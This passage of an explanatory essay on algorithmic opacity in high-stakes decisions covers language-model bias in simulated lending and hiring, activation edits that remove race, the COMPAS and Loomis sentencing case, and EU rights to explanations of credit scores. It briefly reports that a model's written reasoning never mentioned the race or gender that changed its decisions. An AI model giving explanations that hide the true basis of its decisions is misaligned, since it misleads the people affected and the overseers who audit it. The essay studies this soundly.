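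The disparities shrank when the researchers replaced the stated race with a weaker signal. Names that most people perceive as black lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 points. Moving an applicant from the city with the smallest share of black residents in a state to the city with the largest raised the interest rate by 0.06 points but had no statistically significant effect on approvals. But city is a weak indicator of an individual's race, and in twelve states the two cities' shares of black residents differed by less than five points.

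Bowen and colleagues then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%, although the file still stated race.

### Why the same remedy failed elsewhere

Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions. They told the model to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (the main US law against discrimination in lending), to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as an examiner who checks lenders for discrimination. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates between the two versions of an application, in percentage points.

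| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Obey the law | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

None of the instructions helped all four models, and some widened the gap. The instructions also affected which reasons the models chose. Without an instruction, the models chose "other" significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and minority group. That number rose to 35 with the instruction to obey the law and to 29 with the instruction to act as examiners, but fell to 15 with the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood.

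The wording of the instructions probably doesn't explain why Bowen and colleagues had more success. One of their instructions, to comply with fair-lending law, removed about 70% of GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Agarwal and colleagues' very similar instruction barely helped Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen worse.

The way the file signals race is a more likely explanation. If race has its own line, a model told to avoid bias can easily tell which line to ignore, but a line about the neighbourhood could look like ordinary information about the property. This would explain why Llama-3.1-8B's gap halved when the instruction named the neighbourhood, but not why the same instruction did little for the finance model and nothing for Qwen.

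The models and the format differed too. GPT-4 Turbo is more capable than any of the four small models and may follow instructions better. Bowen and colleagues put their sentence directly before each question. Agarwal and colleagues put theirs in the general instructions at the start and used one text format for all the models instead of the format each had learned in training. They accept that this may have weakened the effect.

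However, a study of hiring suggests that greater capability is not enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, along with instructions against bias. The instructions worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in interview rates. The gaps vanished if the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned if the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

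These gaps favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what Bowen and colleagues found for race in lending. It is therefore unsafe to assume that language models always disadvantage the same group. Bowen and colleagues showed that a single sentence can work, but a lender that relied on one would have to repeat the audit with its own files, and again whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

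### Race-blind software at real lenders

Most US mortgage applications already pass through automated underwriting systems, software that recommends approval or refusal according to the rules of government-backed mortgage programmes. These systems may not use race or stand-ins for it such as neighbourhood. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records to compare the systems' recommendations with lenders' decisions.

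In the working paper, Bhutta and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of black applicants and 8% of white ones. If they had followed the race-blind software, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points, mainly because the software's permitted inputs differ between the groups. Black applicants' credit scores, for example, were about 40 points lower on average.

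Among applicants with the same recorded risk factors and the same recommendation from the software, the racial gap in lenders' refusals shrank to 2 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues argue that part of the remaining gap reflects risks missing from their data, such as low cash reserves. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained racial gaps, as one would expect if lenders were responding to risks the researchers couldn't see.

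This is good evidence that lenders seldom treated black and white applicants with the same finances differently, but it doesn't rule out proxy discrimination. In the two-district example, the bank also treats applicants with identical forms alike, and the unfairness comes from what the form leaves out. Bhutta and colleagues did not examine whether every permitted risk factor is a justified basis for a decision. They add that black applicants' worse risk factors may partly result from discrimination earlier in life, for instance at work.

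Bowen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4 Turbo when they gave it real credit scores and no information about race. It recommended interest rates that were 0.30 points higher on average for black borrowers, but accounting for credit risk removed nearly all of that difference. When they revealed the borrowers' race, a gap remained even among borrowers with the same credit risk, although black and white borrowers in the sample fell behind on payments about equally often. Hiding race from the model therefore reduced the gap between borrowers with the same credit risk, even though it didn't make average interest rates equal.

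Simulated lending can show that changing one line in an applicant's file changes a model's answer. Lenders' records can't show this directly, because no real applicant applies twice under two different races. But a simulation cannot show how many people lenders treat unfairly. Bowen and colleagues do not expect lenders to let an off-the-shelf language model underwrite mortgages. Real lenders have fuller files and often a human reviewer, who might catch a bad recommendation or let it stand. Agarwal and colleagues also used only applications that a lender had already refused, so their models' refusal rates can't be applied to ordinary applicants. None of these audits covers the leading models of late 2026.

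### Finding race inside a model and removing it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why a neural network was rejecting black applicants. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, made some progress with open models, whose activations anyone can record. They wrote pairs of sentences about loan applicants that were identical except for the word "Black" or "white". They ran both sentences through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other at each layer, and calculated the main direction of the differences. The further an activation points in that direction, the more strongly the model represents race.

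In one Mistral model, the signal was strong in the last few layers when the question was whether to approve a loan, and also appeared in very early layers when the question was what interest rate to charge. The researchers then replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Howard University, which is historically black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students are black. The signal peaked at the university's name and stayed weak in the rest of the sentence, so the model had apparently taken the university as a sign of race. But nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to one church, so the comparison also varies religion.

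Cook and Kazinnik then reduced the disparity by adding or subtracting a small amount of this direction at each layer. The gap in interest rates fell by about a third on average, and by about 70% in the best case. They chose the amount that worked best on the same simulated applicants, so the improvement might be smaller for new ones. More seriously, they adjusted the model for only one racial group at a time. A lender doing the same would need to know each applicant's race and process the files differently because of it, which is the kind of treatment that fair-lending law is meant to prevent.

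Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem in their hiring study by making the same edit for everyone. At each layer they computed the average activations for inputs associated with black people and with white people, and they used the difference, after rescaling, to define a direction u of length 1. They then found the midpoint b between the two averages along u. During each decision, they replaced every activation v with

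v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v extends along u. If the two averages lie at 3 and 7, for example, the midpoint is 5, and the edit moves every candidate to 5 on that scale while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They made the same edit for gender.

In the four edited open models, the gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The models' scores on a broad test of knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so a company that only rents a model over the internet can't use it.

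When the researchers removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from historically black colleges. The race edit, which the researchers had built from other data, sharply reduced this preference. This suggests the models had inferred race from the college and acted on it, since removing race should have made little difference if the preference had an unrelated cause. A matched-pair audit alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

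Removing race from the activations would probably not help in the two-district example. That network estimates savings from the postcode without needing to infer anyone's race, so the bank would still refuse everyone in South.

Such edits may also work less well on new tasks. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found where a model's activations represented race during admissions decisions and used this to correct hiring decisions. This cut a measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model but did not carry over to hiring in Llama 3.2. They conclude that models represent race differently for different decisions. Karvonen and Marks may have had better results because they edited every layer and derived their directions from scenarios covering many types of decision.

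### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses someone credit to give a specific statement of the principal reasons. A letter telling Ms Okafor that her debts are too high for her income could meet this requirement, but one telling her that she did not meet the bank's internal standards would not.

A major change to Regulation B in 2026 left this duty to give reasons in place. The regulation used to recognise disparate impact, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes as liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. The bank that refuses everyone in South could have faced such a claim unless it could show a business need for using postcodes. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, in force since July 21, stating that the Act does not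 provide for this kind of liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The rule's other main changes concern special credit programmes and discouraging people from applying.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. KPMG (2026) notes that the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, so a mortgage applicant may still have a claim under those. But an accidental proxy now gives her a weaker case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so it matters more that the reasons in her letter are true.

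A language model may give reasons that meet the requirement in form but defeat its purpose. "Other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute, and Agarwal and colleagues think an unexplained "other" comes close to breaking the rule. A specific reason can be worse if it is false. An applicant who reads "collateral" might spend two years saving for a larger deposit, even though the model would not have cited collateral if her house had been in a white neighbourhood. Asking the model for a longer explanation may not help. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

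A lender could test a model's stated reason the way auditors test a decision. If the reason given for a refusal is collateral, the lender can increase the deposit in the file, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. If the model now approves the loan, the deposit affected the decision. If it still refuses, the deposit could also have mattered, because low income and a small deposit might each be enough for a refusal, and the lender would have to change both to find out. The lender would also have to change details that a refusal letter is unlikely to mention, such as the neighbourhood.

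## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts and prison services use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the formula secret. Experts designed the formula by hand, whereas the mortgage models learned theirs from data. It is probably simple enough for a person to read, so the main obstacle to understanding it is secrecy rather than complexity. COMPAS therefore helps to separate these two of Burrell's causes of opacity.

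According to the article *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents have ever been in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 8 or higher as high risk.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis's background with his COMPAS results attached. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales, which measure the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine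 whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated the weights behind it as a trade secret. He relied on a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a death sentence based partly on a report the defence had not seen.

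In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the comparison. Loomis and the judge had seen the same COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score was wrong.

This answers only part of his complaint, because Loomis could check the program's inputs but not how it used them. That mattered in the dispute about gender. Loomis believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise a man's score. The state believed that it compared each man only with other men, which would tend to lower a man's score because men reoffend more often than women. Neither side could prove its account because the formula was secret. The court approved the use of gender without knowing whether it had raised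 or lowered Loomis's score, reasoning that a tool that ignored gender would give inaccurate scores for both sexes.

### Warnings in place of inspection

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must carry these cautions:

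- Northpointe has refused to reveal how the program weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk (Northpointe disputes this).
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
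- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The five cautions are useful to a judge, but they are the same in every report. Suppose two defendants both score 8, one correctly and the other because of a calculation error. The judge reads the same cautions about each. If she then gives all scores half as much weight, she underrates the first defendant's risk and still overrates the second's. The cautions can correct how much she trusts the scores in general, but someone has to examine the calculation to find out which score is wrong.

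In Loomis's case, the trial judge had not seen most of the cautions. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence because the judge said afterwards that it would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but it is hard to verify, because a judge cannot forget a score and decide the same case again, in the way that a language model can be run again without it.

The requirement of independent support also protects defendants less than it seems to. The score adds nothing if the other factors already settle the sentence, but if they would support either probation or prison, it may determine which one the defendant receives, and then its accuracy matters a great deal.

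Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief about the program.

A court could have let an expert for the defence examine the COMPAS formula without destroying the trade secret, by ordering the expert to keep it confidential. That would probably have been enough to check COMPAS, though not a large neural network.

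### Guessing at the formula from outside

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from COMPAS's documentation that people could interpret the program if it were public. According to the documentation, the program multiplies the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, such as history of violence, by fixed weights and adds up the results.

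Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this description on records from Broward County, Florida. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record or other risk factors. If the documentation were right, these scores would form a straight line when plotted against age, but they formed a curve. The documentation therefore seems to be wrong about age, although the test depends on assumptions about missing data that only the company could confirm. Because COMPAS is secret, the news organisation ProPublica also relied on an assumption about age when it accused the program of racial bias in 2016, and Rudin and colleagues think that assumption was wrong.

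Outsiders do not agree on how many facts affect a score. Some researchers have put the number at 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant put it at six and explained that most of the questions assess an offender's needs. Both figures could be right in a sense, because some of the inputs are subscales that summarise many answers. Rudin and colleagues counted 26 questions behind the subscales used for each of the two main scores, to which the program adds the two ages.

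The number of entries matters because clerks make typing errors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another, about 25% of scores based on 28 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁸). With 137 entries, about 75% would. Many of these errors would be too small to change a sentence, but defendants have no way to tell whether an error affected theirs if they cannot recalculate the score.

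### Comparing COMPAS with untrained people

The secrecy of COMPAS is harder to defend if public methods predict about as well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested this on 1,000 defendants from Broward County. They gave people recruited online a short description of each defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled answers were right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). About 48% of the defendants were rearrested, so predicting no rearrest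 for everyone would have been right about 52% of the time.

In its reply, equivant suggested that the researchers had fitted the two-input formula to the same people they tested it on, which can make a formula seem more accurate than it is. This is unlikely to explain the result, because a formula with only two inputs can't be fitted closely to the quirks of thousands of people.

The comparison with untrained people has more serious problems. The 67% came from a majority vote among 20 people. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, found that individuals in the same data averaged 62%, with scores ranging from 38% to 80%. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that the participants saw only facts relevant to risk and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Judges have to read a lot of irrelevant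 material and seldom find out what happened to the people they sentenced.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and varied these conditions. In the original setting they got nearly the same result, with 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple statistical formula of their own. But when the task was to predict violent crime, for which only 11% of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People managed 83% with feedback and 60% without it. (Predicting that nobody would be rearrested also scores 89%, so this says more about people's tendency to overestimate risk than about the quality of COMPAS.)

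A better test is whether a method ranks people correctly. In one state, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten additional facts about each offender, such as work history and drug use, but no feedback. The half of offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, hardly better than chance. The half picked out by the LSI-R, another widely used risk tool, included 74%, and the half picked out by the researchers' own formula included 80%. Statistical tools can therefore be useful to a court, but they don't have to be secret. The researchers' formula was an ordinary logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that anyone could publish, and it did better because it used more information.

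### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin argues that for decisions with high stakes, developers should build models that people can read from the start instead of attaching explanations to models they cannot. One of her examples is this list of rules, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
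3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a computer derived it from the Broward County data. The algorithm searched for the list with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of each additional rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the errors by at least one percentage point. In Broward County, the resulting list made errors of each kind about as often as COMPAS did.

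The list would probably not have given Loomis a better result, since his 12 arrests suggest that he would fall under the third rule. But he would have known exactly why, and could have disputed the count of his offences. Others could object to the first rule, which predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. The judge would also have seen that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who thinks the score includes the current crime may fail to consider it separately.

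Rudin objects to explanations added afterwards because they are approximations. If a simpler model imitates a secret one correctly in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know which group he is in. Even a perfect imitation can mislead. If age and criminal record are correlated with race, an imitation could reproduce the secret model's predictions by using race, even though the secret model never did.

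She thinks secret models persist partly because no company could charge much for a model with only three rules. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the proposal would only require companies to report how well a readable model performs on the same task.

The usual objection to readable models is that they predict less well, and *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) accepts that this sometimes happens. Rudin calls it a myth that it must happen, at least for data that consist of a moderate number of meaningful facts. The evidence on reoffending mostly supports her. Bansak compared a simple formula with a much more complex model that combined many decision trees, and the complex model gave only slightly more reliable probabilities.

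Rudin's claim is harder to extend to images and language. She acknowledges that neural networks greatly improved accuracy on images, though she thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing those gains. OpenAI's sparse language models became easier to understand only by losing some capability. Rudin's remedy is therefore more convincing for a sentencing score, which depends on a few dozen recorded facts, than for a model that has to process a witness statement.

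### Whether a readable model helps the person using it

Even where a readable model is just as accurate as an unreadable one, it might not improve the decisions people make with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but its predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented it.

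Participants who saw the two-fact formula were best at working out what the model would predict. They were no better than other participants at following the model when it was right, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see a formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who could not.

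The probable reason is that the formula took up their attention. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them seeing the formula was hardly a disadvantage. This suggests a better kind of warning than the ones in *Loomis*. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. A note about this on the person's report would be much more informative for the judge than a general caution about groups and individuals, but someone who knows how the score works has to write it.

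Written explanations have not done better in recent experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI system's prediction either alone or with an explanation from a language model. The explanations made participants rely on the system more, but much of the increase was on questions the system got wrong, and participants' overall accuracy did not improve. The analysis that separated right from wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs to be replicated.

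*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern when participants saw the AI's answer first and then the explanation. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, but their confidence rose. The published test statistics imply a sample of about 27, which is too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy.

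These results are evidence against the idea that a judge will use a score more wisely if she can see how it works, but they are weaker evidence about transparency for defendants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public and, in the first experiment, paid them a flat $2.50 however well they did. A defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for a mistake and can spend hours on one client's score. She also needs the formula for a different purpose, to work out what the score should have been and compare it with the one in the report. This is close to the one task at which the simple, visible formula clearly helped participants.

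### The scores in use

In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Kentucky already required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and several other states required or encouraged their use. By 2018 courts and corrections agencies had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article, reports that judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on such scores over the past decade to set the length of sentences, a use the Wisconsin court ruled out for COMPAS, and to decide on early release.

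## The refused phone contract: European rulings on explaining a credit score

The Wisconsin court let judges see a secret score as long as they also saw a list of warnings. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, including much smaller ones. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known in the proceedings as CK. It refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her a poor risk.

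### The dispute in Austria

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how it had reached the rating. By then the company had sent her a score and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that CK had been given enough information, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

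CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which found clear signs that the company's information was false. That information showed that CK had very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert listed what she would need: the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers count the same. The expert also wanted the company to release the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

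The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, how much of this is required by EU law. In such cases, the CJEU interprets the law and the national court decides the dispute. The CJEU's ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), depends on several provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| Provision | Content |
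|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | People are protected from decisions made entirely by automated means if these have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree |
| Article 22(2) | Exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
| Article 22(3) | Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision |
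| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | The company must tell people that it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Article 15(1)(h) | People can request the same information |
| Article 12(1) | The information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language |

### When a score counts as a decision

All of this applies only to automated decisions, and credit agencies have long maintained that they make none. The CJEU paused CK's case until it had settled this question in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), that case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

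A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

If SCHUFA had been right, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation. The agency would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse loan applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores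 only under one of the article's exceptions.

The ruling deals sensibly with the official who lets a machine's refusal stand because overruling it is risky for her. If she almost never overrules the machine, her signature doesn't turn its refusal into a human decision. But the court did not say how often lenders must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A bank that approves three in ten applicants with low scores could argue that its staff make the decisions. If a court accepted this, the other seven might lose their right to an explanation under the GDPR, even if the bank refused them mainly because of their scores.

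German law also bars lenders from using a score calculated exclusively from address data. The rule would apply to the bank in the two-district example, which judged people by postcode alone, but the bank could comply by adding one more fact, such as age, and still refuse nearly everyone in South. The German court seriously doubted whether this statute was compatible with the GDPR.

### What CK must be told

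The GDPR's articles on automated decisions give people a right to information, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. Legal scholars had therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The CJEU held that it does, mainly because CK has a right to contest the decision and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

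The court also compared translations of "meaningful information". Some versions emphasise that the information should be useful or relevant, others that it should be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so the law requires a company to give information that is both useful and easy to understand.

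Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which data it used. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The company must do this even if the calculation is complex. If it rated her by a different method from the one it described, it must explain why the two results differed.

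Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK would learn nothing from a neural network's weights, and many customers would find even a short formula hard to use. The court suggested the simpler option of telling her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check. The Vienna court pointed out that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information without anyone noticing, as seems to have happened to CK. The CJEU's requirement to describe the method actually applied makes a false account unlawful, but it doesn't give CK a way to detect one. She can check her own data for errors, but the court did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores. A regulator or judge may therefore still need the formula,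 even though it isn't a sufficient explanation for CK.

### Weighing trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case, and a national law can't fix the result in advance.

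Under such a procedure, a judge in Loomis's position could at least have found out whether COMPAS raised or lowered a man's score. But more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court, judges were still working out what the company had to tell her about a contract worth €120 a year. Few customers would go to this trouble, so the right will probably help most people only if companies change their standard letters or regulators check them without waiting for a complaint.

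### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on output from certain high-risk AI systems, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

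Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help applicants whose bank does consider each file. But they have to ask the bank, which must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that buys its scores may be able to say that a low score counted heavily, but not why the score was low. The CJEU closed that gap in the SCHUFA case, but it could reopen for decisions that fall outside the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an opinion piece published by the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 will probably have a limited effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide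 the same right, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. In its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) gave the date as 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act was due to apply. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, changed the timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the general date unchanged but the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring postponed to 2 December 2027.

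The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in Chapter III, Section 1, which starts 16 months later. An applicant refused today could argue that listing in Annex III, to which Article 86 refers, is enough. The bank would reply that nothing on the list is legally high-risk yet. The bank's reading seems more natural, so applicants cannot safely count on the right before December 2027.

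Even then it may not cover every credit score. Under the amended rules, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.) A credit agency that kept its old design could apparently stay outside Article 86 indefinitely.

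The omnibus did not change the rights CK relied on. The European Parliament and Council state that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two articles of the Act on the use of personal data. One of these lets companies process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This would make audits like those of the mortgage models easier. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in a separate bill, but the omnibus adopted in July 2026 did not include that change.

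### One decision, several true explanations

The CJEU suggested telling CK what change would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can give them without disclosing its model. To produce one, a computer searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision.

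Suppose a phone company gives applicants one point for every €100 of monthly income and two points for every year at their current address, and subtracts four points for every late payment in the past year. It accepts anyone with at least 30 points. Ms Huber earns €2,100 a month, has lived at her address for five years and has paid one bill late, so her score is 21 + 10 − 4 = 27. The company can truthfully tell her, "With €300 more monthly income you would have been accepted." It could also truthfully say that she would have been accepted if she had paid the bill on time (31 points) or lived at her address for another year and a half (30 points). Which change is smallest depends on how the company compares €300 of monthly income with 18 months at an address.

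A feature attribution answers a different question, namely how much each fact raised or lowered the score compared with some reference group. A popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017 and based on a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. It starts from the average score in the reference group, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how the expected score changes. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. For n facts, the attribution of fact i is

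φ<sub>i</sub> = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, B is the set of facts revealed before i, and v is the expected score given the facts revealed so far. The phone company's score simply adds up points, so the order makes no difference, and each attribution is Ms Huber's points minus the group's average points.

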